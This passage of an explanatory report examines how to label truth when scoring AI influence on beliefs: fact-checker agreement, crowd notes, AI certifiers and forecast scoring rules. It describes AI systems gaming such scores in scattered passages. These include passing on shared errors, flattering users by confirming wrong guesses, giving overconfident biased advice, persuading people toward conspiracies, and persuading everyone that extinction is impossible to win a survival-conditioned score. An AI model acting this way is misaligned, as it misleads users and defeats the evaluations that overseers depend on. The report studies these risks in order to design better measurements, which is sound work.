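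*“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found much closer agreement. The researchers used software to match claims checked by Snopes, a site that investigates rumours, with claims checked by PolitiFact. Of 749 matches, 521 had the same rating. The researchers then read the other 228 and sorted them by the reason for the difference.

| Reason for the different ratings | Cases |
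|---|---|
| Snopes had a more specific category, such as "satire" or "miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The two emphasised different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes found the claim unproven and PolitiFact found it false | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The single contradiction between Snopes and PolitiFact concerned a remark by the politician Ben Carson that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes took him to mean illegal immigrants, while PolitiFact thought he could have meant any American.

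One contradiction in 749 is an impressive result, but it overstates how well the labels agree. The researchers sorted the cases after reading both verdicts, when it is easy to find some reason for a difference. The 57 mismatched claims shouldn't count as agreement or disagreement, which leaves 692. Anyone running a study has to decide whether to label a claim false or leave it out, so the 13 cases of "unproven" against "false" should count as disagreements. Adding the one contradiction gives disagreement on about 2% of claims, with the 59 differences of emphasis still open to argument.

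It can also be hard to tell whether two fact-checkers disagreed about a statement or only one of them checked it. In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) took 513 of Donald Trump's first-term statements that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse and found 397 of them in the *Post*'s database of his false and misleading claims. They attribute the 116 missing statements mainly to the two organisations choosing different statements to check. However, the database contains only statements that the *Post* judged misleading, so the *Post* may have checked some of the missing ones and found them acceptable. The ratings partly support this second explanation, as 35% of the "half true" statements were missing, compared with about 20% of those rated worse.

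A better test used the 64 statements that PolitiFact rated "true" or "mostly true". Only one appeared in the *Post*'s database. Markowitz and colleagues also drew 100 PolitiFact checks at random and found that FactCheck.org had covered 21 of them and never disagreed with PolitiFact about whether the statement was true. With so few statements, the real rate of disagreement could still be as high as 13%.

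The organisations agreed less about how misleading a statement was. Across 109 statements that both rated, the correlation was 0.45. The *Post* gave Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection four Pinocchios, its worst ordinary rating. PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received an award for donating land. A scorer who turned these ratings into probabilities would get very different truth labels from the two organisations.

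### Can fact-checking be objective?

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Uscinski and Butler argued that fact-checkers wrongly assume political facts are unambiguous, so that anyone who contradicts them must be lying. They thought this assumption leads fact-checkers to treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one, and to rate predictions about events that haven't happened yet. In their view, much of the disagreement between politicians is about how to interpret the facts, and a rating closes off that debate.

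Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the critics had taken some of their examples from news outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently, and had then generalised to the whole profession. She wanted them to look at dedicated organisations and count cases. Her own study, described in Ballotpedia's *Academic studies of political fact checking*, found that the three main American fact-checkers were highly consistent in how they judged campaign advertisements in 2008 and 2012. A table in the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers the same organisations and elections. It lists 150 claims checked by at least two of them, with agreement of 95% or more in every combination.

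Uscinski (2015) replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* that agreement among fact-checkers doesn't show that they are accurate, because fact-checkers with the same political bias would also agree. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims that nobody can verify, such as predictions and disputed explanations of social and economic events.

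Later data partly support both sides. As Amazeen said, fact-checkers usually agree on plain truths and falsehoods, so these verdicts are not just a matter of taste. Fact-checkers agree less often on half-truths, where a statement mixes several facts or depends on interpretation. Uscinski and Butler thought fact-checkers handled these cases badly.

Studies of agreement can't rule out shared bias. Markowitz and colleagues looked for it by repeating their comparison for Joe Biden's first 100 days, but they had only 11 statements, and they measured whether both organisations had checked a statement, not whether the verdicts were fair to both parties. They also checked ten Trump statements themselves without using published fact-checks. All four researchers agreed on eight, and three of the four agreed on the other two. This is useful evidence that the verdicts follow from the sources, though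 the sample is small and the four researchers may also share a bias.

Researchers building an accuracy-conditioned score can avoid most of the dispute over what is true by choosing which statements to include. Unlike fact-checkers, who have to respond to whatever a politician says, they can split a compound claim into separate facts, leave out predictions and disputed causes, and keep only statements that documents can settle. These labels are more reliable, but they cover less of what people argue about in politics.

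### What crowds can judge

Large groups of ordinary readers are cheaper than professionals and can cover far more posts, but individually they are unreliable. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) had paid online workers judge statements that professionals had already checked, and found low agreement among the workers. When workers judged the same statements on different rating scales, the resulting rankings correlated at only about 0.4 for statements checked by PolitiFact and 0.3 for those checked by an Australian fact-checker.

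The average of many people's answers can be accurate even when individuals agree little, because mistakes they make independently cancel out. Mistakes they share, such as those of people who follow the same party, don't cancel out, but looking at evidence helps reduce them. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) compared people who judged news items without help with people who first searched for or reviewed evidence. Using evidence led to far more items that people agreed were either not misleading at all or extremely misleading, and it reduced the gap between liberals and conservatives.

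The researchers in that study compared the correlation between the crowd and the journalists with the correlation between one journalist and another. This is a sensible standard, because journalists don't agree perfectly with one another and it would be unreasonable to expect a crowd to agree perfectly with them.

Community Notes, the system on the social network X, uses crowds in a different way. Users write short corrections to posts, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. A simple majority would let the larger political camp decide. To prevent that, X's published algorithm fits a model in which the rating that user *u* gives note *n* is approximately

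$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

*μ* is the average rating, and *i_u* is how generously the user tends to rate. *f_u* and *f_n* place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm infers from past ratings. If a note appeals only to one side, the product *f_u f_n* accounts for its support. *i_n* measures the note's remaining appeal, which is its appeal to people who usually disagree, and X shows the note only if *i_n* is high enough.

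This makes the system harder to manipulate, since a group that wants to get a note published has to include raters who look like opponents. But broad appeal is different from truth. A correct note that one side refuses to accept won't appear, and neither side will correct a mistake that both make. A post without a note may be true or false, so these notes can supply labels for some false claims but hardly any true ones.

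*Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compared people who write Community Notes with "Snopers", users who reply to posts with links to professional fact-checks. The two groups rarely assessed the same post, but when they did, their majority verdicts matched 80.2% of the time. Agreement was much higher on posts considered misleading than on posts considered accurate. Snopers pass on professional verdicts, so the study indirectly compares the crowd with fact-checkers, though a Snoper may link to an article that doesn't quite fit the post.

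### From disagreement to error

Disagreement between two raters gives an estimate of how often each is wrong. Suppose both judge statements as true or false, and each is wrong at a rate *e*, independently of the other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The chance that only the first is wrong is *e*(1 − *e*), and the chance that only the second is wrong is the same, so the rate of disagreement *d* is

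$$d = 2e(1-e)$$

Solving for the error rate gives

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

If two raters disagree on 18% of statements, the square root is √0.64 = 0.8, so each is wrong about 10% of the time. The table applies the formula to the comparisons above.

| Comparison | Disagreement | Implied error for each |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact and the *Post*, campaign statements (Lim) | 36% | 24% |
| Snopes and PolitiFact, ratings grouped into broad categories (Lee and colleagues) | 26% | 15% |
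| Snopes and PolitiFact, contradictions only (Lee and colleagues) | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Note writers and Snopers (*Community Notes vs. Snoping*) | 20% | 11% |

The two middle rows come from the same 749 claims, so the definition of disagreement matters more than the formula. The estimates in the first two rows are also rough because the formula assumes only two possible verdicts. With more than two, two raters can both be wrong and still disagree.

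The formula also assumes that both raters are equally accurate. If one were perfect and the other were wrong 18% of the time, they would also disagree on 18% of statements, so the rate of disagreement can't show which rater is better.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Imagine 1,000 statements on which only the first rater is wrong about 90, only the second is wrong about another 90, and both are wrong about 10. They disagree on 180 statements, and each has made 100 mistakes. Now suppose both had relied on the same outdated reference book and made the same mistake on 100 more. They would still disagree on 180, but each would have made 200 mistakes. For true-or-false verdicts, the exact relationship is

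$$\text{average error} = \frac{d}{2}+s$$

where *s* is the share of statements that both get wrong. Disagreement sets a minimum for the average error, which is 9% here, but sets no useful maximum because nobody can observe *s* without a third source that is known to be right.

This is a numerical version of Uscinski's objection, and fact-checkers do share sources. In one of the 13 cases where Snopes and PolitiFact differed, the claim was a rumour that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine shortly before his heart attack. Snopes called it unproven. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it false in an article that cited the Snopes check. Citing earlier reporting is good journalism, but it means PolitiFact's verdict wasn't independent of Snopes's.

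The same problem limits the value of extra raters. If three independent raters are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three take their answer from the same source, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single rater. Altuncu and colleagues also criticise simple majority votes among fact-checkers for assuming that every organisation is equally credible and thorough, and free from political bias.

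### When one AI system checks another

AI fact-checkers are now the usual certifier for large studies because no team of people could rate tens of thousands of claims, but they create a risk of circularity. Suppose many web pages repeat a mistake, and two language models learn it from similar training text. One model repeats the mistake to users, who come to believe it, and the other, acting as certifier, labels it true. The users have moved away from the truth, but the score counts this as an improvement. The better the first model is at passing on the mistake, the higher it scores.

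Web search reduces this risk because the certifier can find a reliable source that contradicts what it learned in training. Some risk remains because both models may find the same unreliable page, and some pages now contain text that another AI system wrote. Using a certifier from a different developer helps for the same reason and has the same limit.

Validation studies compare an AI fact-checker's ratings with people's. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between AI and professional ratings was high, at 0.84, but a correlation doesn't detect a consistent bias. If the AI had rated every claim 20 points lower out of 100, the correlation would have been the same, but many more claims would have fallen below the accuracy cut-off of 50.

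*NewsBench* found this kind of bias. Its AI judge agreed moderately well with the experts overall, but it tended to reject claims they had accepted, and it was much less reliable when it called a claim false than when it confirmed one.

A senior fact-checker then reviewed over 200 claims that the AI had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the AI was either right or had found a real ambiguity. For example, one report had said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. After this review, about 85% of the AI's "false" verdicts were found to be correct or defensible. The figures imply that the experts' labels had contradicted roughly 38% of those verdicts, so treating the labels as final would have more than doubled the AI's apparent error rate for these verdicts.

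This result raises confidence in the AI judge but lowers confidence in the labels used to test it. The review covered only claims on which the AI and the experts disagreed in one direction, so if both had accepted a false claim, nobody would have rechecked it. To find shared errors, reviewers also have to check a random sample of the claims on which everyone agrees, preferably against original documents.

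The choice of which claims to rate can matter as much as the quality of the ratings. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues published two analyses of the same conversations from their conspiracy experiments, both using ratings from Perplexity's Sonar. The earlier one, in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, averaged all the claims. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be accurate, its claims scored 90 when it promoted a theory and 91 when it argued against one, a difference that could be due to chance. The later analysis kept only concrete and relevant claims, and the scores were 85.6 and 89.9. For the model without safeguards, the share of claims in favour of a theory that were rated false rose from 19.7% in the earlier analysis to 26.5% in the later one.

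The later method is probably better, since harmless background facts can hide a few important falsehoods. But both sets of numbers depend on how claims are selected as well as on the model's accuracy. A developer who saw the results first could choose the more flattering method, so the rules for selecting claims need to be fixed in advance, like the weights on true and false statements.

### Governments and platforms as certifiers

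Official bodies already certify many facts. A statistics office publishes the unemployment rate, and a court decides whether someone committed a crime. Their findings are useful as truth labels when the body has clear methods and is independent of the government. The risk of capture is greater when the government also sets rules for AI systems, because it may have an interest in what people learn about it from those systems.

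In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the large language models that federal agencies buy. The order requires these models to be truth-seeking, which includes prioritizing historical accuracy and scientific inquiry and acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It also requires them to be ideologically neutral, and gives "diversity, equity and inclusion" as its main example of an ideology that distorts their answers.

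There is a reasonable case for the order. Any buyer can ask for an accurate product. One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, which is an error by any ordinary standard. The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty also fits with scores such as the Brier gain, which penalise false confidence.

Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the government was using its buying power to impose its views on models that the public also uses. Developers usually sell much the same model to everyone, so a change made to win a federal contract could affect private users. Critics also argued that the order treats one side's ideas as ideology and could discourage developers from correcting real biases in their models.

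The order's main gap for measurement is that it requires truthfulness without naming anyone to certify disputed facts. If an agency and a developer disagree about whether an answer is accurate or ideological, someone in government has to decide, and that judgement may change with the administration. The same would be true of a similar order from a president of the other party. The order also concerns what models say, so a model could comply and still leave users with false beliefs.

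Private companies have made similar choices. Meta paid independent organisations to check posts on Facebook and Instagram, and gave less prominence to posts they rated false. In January 2025 it announced that it would end this programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users, like those on X. The announcement left the programme in place in other countries. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Fact-checking organisations rejected the charge and pointed out that Meta itself had decided what happened to the posts.

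Professional fact-checkers and crowds mostly reach the same verdict on posts that both have judged, but they rarely judge the same posts. Replacing one with the other therefore changes which claims get a verdict. This evidence doesn't show that either system is better overall.

Professional fact-checking has also shrunk. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active projects worldwide for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. In 2025, 10 projects started and more than 30 stopped, amid money problems and political attacks. The 6% fall is modest, but it could affect even studies that never use a fact-checker's rating directly, because an AI system that looks up a rumour on the web often depends on someone having investigated it. If nobody has, the system may find only the pages that spread the rumour.

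## How are forecasts scored before and after they resolve?

Researchers can score a forecast against the later event or finding that settles it, called its resolution. If an AI system raises someone's credence that a bridge will open by June, anyone can check in June whether it has opened. Scoring by resolution avoids many disputes about who decides what is true, but the researcher has to wait, and one outcome is weak evidence of whether the AI gave good advice. In the meantime, a researcher can use a proxy label, such as a market price or an expert panel's forecast. Scores based on proxy labels reward an AI system for moving people toward the market or panel, whether or not the market or panel turns out to be right.

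### From question to score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an assistant helps people forecast air traffic.

1. She writes a question with a date and a source: "Will Heathrow Airport's published figures show more than 7 million passengers for March?" These details are the resolution criteria.
2. In February, she randomly assigns people to the assistant or a control group and asks for their credences. One person in the assistant group answers 0.50.
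3. That person talks with the assistant and now answers 0.70. The control group also answers again at about the same time, so that neither group has seen later news.
4. The researcher waits for the airport to publish its figures.
5. If the answer is yes, the user's Brier gain (the fall in squared distance from the truth) is 0.50² − 0.30² = 0.16. If the answer is no, it is 0.50² − 0.70² = −0.24. The researcher averages the gains and subtracts the control group's average.

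Using questions that have already resolved, with the answers hidden, would be quicker than waiting for new questions to resolve. But *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims about AI forecasting, warns that such tests are error-prone and that many have leaked information about the outcome to the model.

The question also has to be one on which good advice could help. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt for screening tournament questions. Under that prompt, a question's answer shouldn't be almost certain, and more research should change the forecast. The prompt includes a coin toss as an example of a bad question. An honest assistant would leave a user's forecast for the toss at 0.50, so its score wouldn't improve.

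Sometimes a question can't be resolved as planned, for example because the airport changes how it counts passengers. The researcher should decide in advance when to void a question, which means dropping it for both groups. If the criteria are ambiguous, someone who hasn't seen the forecasts can choose the most natural reading or void the question. Giving an ambiguous question a label of 0.5 would reward the assistant for making people unsure.

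Voiding questions can bias the result if one outcome leads to voiding more often than the other. Suppose 100 events each have a 0.7 chance of happening, and 70 of them happen. An overconfident assistant that moves everyone's forecasts from 0.50 to 0.90 has an average Brier gain of zero. If the researcher voids 10 of the 30 questions on which the event didn't happen, the average rises to +0.06, and the assistant appears to have helped.

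Scoring too early has a similar effect. A question such as "Will the company launch its product by the end of December?" can resolve to yes in March, but it can't resolve to no until then. If the researcher calculates scores in June, all the resolved questions of this kind will have resolved to yes, so an assistant that raised every credence would score very well. She can avoid this by scoring each question only after its deadline, even if the event happens earlier.

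Questions that resolve early may be unrepresentative in other ways. ForecastBench is a continuing test that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, pointed out that only a fraction of the questions had resolved, and that most of those were short-range.

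### How much of a score is luck?

In the airport example, suppose the event had a 0.7 chance of happening, so the assistant's advice was exactly right. The user still loses 0.24 three times in ten. The expected gain is 0.7 × 0.16 − 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.04, which is small compared with the difference between the two possible results.

The standard deviation of the gain, a measure of how much it varies from question to question, is about 0.18. Averaging over *n* independent questions divides this by √*n*. With 84 questions, the standard error of the average is 0.02, so the expected gain of 0.04 is two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If an event has a chance *q* of happening and good advice moves users from *p₀* to *q*, the number of questions needed is

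$$n = \frac{16\,q(1-q)}{(q-p_0)^2}$$

| Users move from 0.50 to the true chance of | Expected Brier gain | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0025 | 1,584 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 384 |
| 0.70 | 0.04 | 84 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 | 9 |

A study with 84 questions would still have only about a 50% chance of passing the threshold, because its measured average is as likely to fall below 0.04 as above it. The researcher would need about 170 questions for an 80% chance.

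A 0.04 improvement in Brier score would be large in practice. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that superforecasters score 0.096 on ForecastBench and the general public scores about 0.121, where lower is better. An assistant that made ordinary people as accurate as superforecasters would therefore improve their scores by only about 0.025 on average.

Recruiting more users doesn't solve the problem. If 10,000 people all move from 0.50 to 0.70 on the same question, they all gain 0.16 or all lose 0.24, depending on how it resolves.

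The questions also have to be independent. A single financial shock may cause forecasts about share prices, interest rates and unemployment in the same month to all fail. If the gains on any two questions had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error in the airport example would never fall below about 0.04, however many questions the researcher added. The quiz by Liu and colleagues, in which AI and human persuaders argued for right and wrong answers, had hundreds of participants but only 18 forecasting questions. Some were related, such as whether Tesla's share price would rise and whether the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would rise. The forecasting results therefore depended heavily on how a few events turned out.

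### Do AI assistants improve people's forecasts?

The best-known experiment on this question used models that are now a few generations old. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked people to forecast six quantities for the end of December, such as the number of commercial flights in operation and the dollar's value in roubles. The 991 people in the final analysis each had access to one of three assistants. The first was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to follow good forecasting practice. The second was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The third, given to the control group, was a weaker, older model instructed not to give forecasts.

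The researchers measured the distance between each forecast and the actual figure. They removed extreme errors and divided the rest by the spread of errors in the control group, so that they could combine forecasts made in different units, such as flights and roubles. A lower score means a more accurate forecast.

| Assistant | Average error, six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
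|---|---|---|
| Older model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, good practice | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, biased and overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Both versions of GPT-4 Turbo helped, and the difference between them across all six questions combined could have been due to chance. The version that gave good advice did better only after the researchers left out a question about the Bitcoin network's computing power, a choice they made after seeing the data.

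The deliberately biased assistant may have improved people's forecasts because most people had little idea of the right order of magnitude. Asked directly about the number of flights, it gave a forecast that was 46% too high, yet its users had an average error of 0.03 on that question, compared with 0.39 in the control group. A forecast that is 46% too high is still useful to someone who doesn't know whether the answer is in the thousands or the millions. On the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea, the biased assistant's forecast was nearly six times the true figure. Its users had an error of 0.68, about as bad as the control group's 0.71, while users of the good assistant had an error of 0.34.

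The experiment also couldn't show whether overconfidence does harm, because participants gave a single number for each quantity and didn't say how sure they were. Someone who was certain there were 100,000 flights got the same score as someone who guessed 100,000 but wouldn't have been surprised by 50,000. An overconfident assistant mainly makes people's probabilities worse, and measuring that would require a Brier gain. Participants also didn't forecast before using the assistant, so we can compare the groups but can't calculate how far any one person's forecast moved.

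*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a more recent, small pilot study of probability forecasts. Teams of three discussed questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on future events, and then each person gave their own probabilities. The questions resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams had no AI, while the others used one of four models, from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming sorted the AI users into three groups by how they had worked.

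| Forecasters | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four AI models alone | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 AI users had an average score of about 0.136, only slightly better than people without AI. That small difference combines a large apparent benefit for some users with a large apparent harm for others. Those who used the AI to check a guess scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. Ming suggests that they used the model to firm up their reasoning instead of challenging it. An agreeable assistant that confirmed wrong guesses would have this effect.

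However, Ming did not assign people to a way of working, so the nine best forecasters might have done well anyway. They were more curious and intellectually humble than the other AI users, and both traits also predicted accuracy among people who had no AI. Each of the two extreme groups had only nine people, and teammates had talked over the same questions, so the results are best treated as a reason to run a larger experiment, which Ming is preparing. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, says that Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment does not isolate why the assistants helped, and that Ming's pilot is preliminary.

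Another way to detect AI influence is to check whether people have started to make the same mistakes as AI systems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found no sign that models' errors had spread to users of Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts. Those users were experienced forecasters who care about their records, so other people may be easier to influence. The study also did not randomly give some forecasters AI assistance, and its authors say they can't firmly attribute either a shift or the lack of one to AI.

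AI systems' forecasts have become much better since 2023. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The comparison relies on extrapolation, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Better forecasts raise the potential benefit of AI advice, but in Ming's pilot even the people who mostly adopted the AI's answers were less accurate than the models alone. An experiment that measures people's credences before and after advice from one of the newest systems, on a hundred or more independent questions, would show much more clearly than either study whether the advice moves beliefs toward the truth.

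### Scoring a forecast before it resolves

A developer can't wait two years to find out whether this month's model misleads people about the next two years. The obvious solution is to replace the outcome with a proxy label *m*, a probability that someone else has already given:

$$\text{proxy gain} = (p_0-m)^2-(p_1-m)^2$$

This has the same form as the expected Brier gain, with *m* in place of the true chance *q*. It is highest when the user ends up at exactly *m*. Subtracting the expected Brier gain from the proxy gain shows how wrong it can be:

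$$\text{error in the score} = 2(p_1-p_0)(m-q)$$

The proxy gain differs from the expected Brier gain by twice the user's shift multiplied by the panel's error. Suppose a panel gives an event a 0.40 chance when its true chance is 0.70, and a user starts at 0.50. If an assistant moves her to 0.70, the proxy gain is −0.08, but the expected Brier gain is +0.04. If it moves her to 0.40 instead, the proxy gain is +0.01 and the expected Brier gain is −0.05, so the proxy has the wrong sign in both cases.

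An accurate proxy gives the assistant an immediate score that doesn't depend on the luck of a single outcome. If the panel's 0.70 is right, the assistant that moves the user to 0.70 scores +0.04. Whether the proxy is a good substitute for the outcome depends on the assumption behind each label.

| Proxy | What it assumes | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | Traders are well informed, have enough money at stake and aren't manipulating the price | Moving users toward the price |
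| Expert-panel median | The experts' mistakes mostly cancel out | Moving users toward the typical expert |
| Reciprocal scoring | Panel members expect one another to work hard and be accurate | Moving users toward the panel's median |
| Peer prediction | People's information is related only through the outcome | Moving users toward the answers of their peers |

Market prices are hard to beat. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions, compared 527 entries with a forecaster that copied the market price it was shown. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries did significantly worse than the copier and none did significantly better. Before that correction, one AI system and the superforecasters' median beat it.

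Before a question resolves, the price in a busy prediction market is a reasonable label for scoring forecasts, but a system that knows something the market doesn't will lose points for forecasts that reflect it. An influential AI system could also move the price toward its own forecast if many of its users bet on its advice, which would make the forecast seem correct. Researchers can reduce this problem by using markets that are large compared with the number of users, or a price from before the system's release, though an old price won't reflect recent news.

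Expert panels can be wrong as a group. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters and 47 specialists to predict the results of a trial in which beginners attempted laboratory tasks. The median forecast was that 12% of beginners with only internet access would succeed at three core tasks, but 7% did. If an AI system had moved a user's estimate from 5% to 12%, it would have received the highest possible score when judged against the panel's median, even though the user's error had grown from 2 percentage points to 5.

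### Reciprocal scoring

Experts have little reason to work hard on a forecast that will never be proved right or wrong. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing good forecasters into two independent groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes accuracy as a focal point, because if everyone expects the others to aim for it, the best guess about their answer is the most accurate answer.

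Other focal points are possible. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they agree. They would answer zero if they made no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious work. Any of the three answers wins if everyone gives it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and they expect it to lead everyone to the same figure, their best choice is to do it too.

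The method can also discourage people from using what only they know. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of paying people when their labels for a picture match. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" if she thinks nobody else will know the species. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

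Karger and colleagues tested the method in a randomised experiment with 1,284 people and ten forecasting tasks. They told one group that it would earn more for accurate forecasts and another that it would earn more for predicting the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. A control group had no such incentive. Both groups with incentives made more accurate forecasts than the control group, and the difference between those two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

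This is good evidence that people will try to be accurate when predicting the answers of a respected panel. But as Lehmann notes, it did not test the central idea of two similar groups predicting each other, because the participants were ordinary people predicting a separate team of superforecasters. They may have thought the superforecasters' answer was a much better guide to the truth than their own.

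The second study did use two teams of superforecasters, who predicted each other's forecasts of how 13 government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The forecasts were for what would happen if a policy began immediately, with everything else the same. Comparing ordinary forecasts with and without a mask mandate would have been misleading, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when an outbreak is severe. The two teams' medians were fairly similar. Karger and colleagues say the resulting recommendations hold up well in hindsight. But agreement between the teams doesn't establish that they were right, because nobody could observe what would have happened under the policies that governments didn't choose.

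To apply this method to AI influence, a researcher would use the panel's median as the proxy label and score users by how far they moved toward it. The panel must not consult the AI system being tested. If both teams read the same confident forecast from that system, each has good reason to expect the other to repeat it. Their medians will then agree, and users who move toward the system's forecast will score well even if it is wrong.

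### Peer prediction

Peer prediction goes further and does without a trusted panel. It scores people by comparing their answers with those of others who face the same question. The simplest version rewards agreement, which fails immediately because everyone can agree by always answering yes. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Water from Two Rocks*, build on a better idea. In its simplest form for yes-or-no answers, the score is

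$$\text{agreement on the same question}-\text{agreement on different questions}$$

Two people who always answer yes agree 100% of the time, whether their answers are to the same question or to different ones, so they score zero. Now suppose half the true answers are yes, and two people research each question separately and are each right 80% of the time. They agree on the same question 68% of the time, when both are right or both are wrong. One person's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question 50% of the time. Their score is the difference, 0.18.

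This works only if the two people's information is independent once the outcome is known, meaning that it is correlated only because the truth affects what both of them see. AI advice breaks that assumption. Suppose both people copy an AI system whose answers are random, half yes and half no. Their answers match 100% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time across different questions, for a score of 0.50. They are right only half the time, yet they score far higher than the two careful researchers. Using peer prediction to judge the AI system's influence would therefore reward the system for making everyone give the same answers.

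Kong and Schoenebeck show that when the assumption holds, honest forecasts score at least as well under this method as any other strategy. But people who all swapped "success" and "failure" could score just as highly, so a researcher would need outside information to tell which answer is which.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for getting honest answers when the true answer isn't known and concluded that the experimental evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. In one experiment, people playing a simple peer-prediction game quickly learned to coordinate on untruthful answers that paid better, while people on a flat fee were more honest. The game made coordination unusually easy, but the result shows what can happen when the same people play repeatedly. Another method, the Bayesian truth serum, asks people for their own answer and for the answers they expect from others. Most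 experiments on it have told participants, without explaining why, that honesty would earn them the most, so these experiments mainly test whether people believe that claim.

The evidence is stronger for scoring people against the average of many forecasts. Lehmann cites a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues in which this method improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as ordinary Brier scoring did. Like reciprocal scoring, it motivates people to work, but it can't correct an error that most of the group shares.

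### Forecasting the year 2100

These methods matter most for questions that will resolve too late for anyone to use the answer. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommended reciprocal scoring for forecasts of disasters that could destroy humanity or its prospects. They argued that it would be worth doing even if it improved planning only one to five years ahead.

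The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied this approach in 2022, when 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some questions ran to 2100. Participants forecast alone, then exchanged arguments in teams and could revise their answers. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for the most distant questions because the outcomes would not be known in time to award prizes.

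The median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, while the median expert gave it 6%. Months of discussion did little to close the gap, even though participants had incentives to persuade one another.

Because the panels disagree, the sign of a score can depend on which panel's median the researcher uses as the label. Suppose an AI system persuades an expert to go from 0.06 to 0.01. The proxy gain is +0.0025 with the superforecasters' median as the label and −0.0025 with the experts' median. Both values are small because the probabilities are small.

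Waiting for the outcome would not settle the matter fairly either. If humanity survives, the expert's Brier gain is +0.0035. If it doesn't, the gain is −0.0965, but nobody will be there to calculate it. Lehmann describes a smaller version of this problem, in which an adviser who will be paid only if the firm survives has every reason to put the risk of bankruptcy at zero. An AI system scored only in worlds where humanity survived would do best by persuading everyone that extinction was impossible.

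A researcher can still score people's forecasts on related questions with earlier deadlines. If an assistant moves people toward the truth about outbreaks over the next three years, that is some reason to trust its effect on their views about pandemics later in the century. But accuracy over three years may not predict accuracy over eighty, and nobody has been able to measure whether it does. Lehmann describes one attempt to test peer prediction for long-term forecasting, in which every group of participants did worse than random guessing.

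### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike in the cases so far, what an AI system tells its users can change the outcome. Suppose the depositors of a sound bank have a credence of 0.05 that it will fail this month, and an AI system raises this to 0.60. They rush to withdraw their money, and the run makes the bank fail. Their Brier gain is 0.95² − 0.40² = +0.74. Without the run, the bank would have survived, and the same shift would have scored 0.05² − 0.60² = −0.36.

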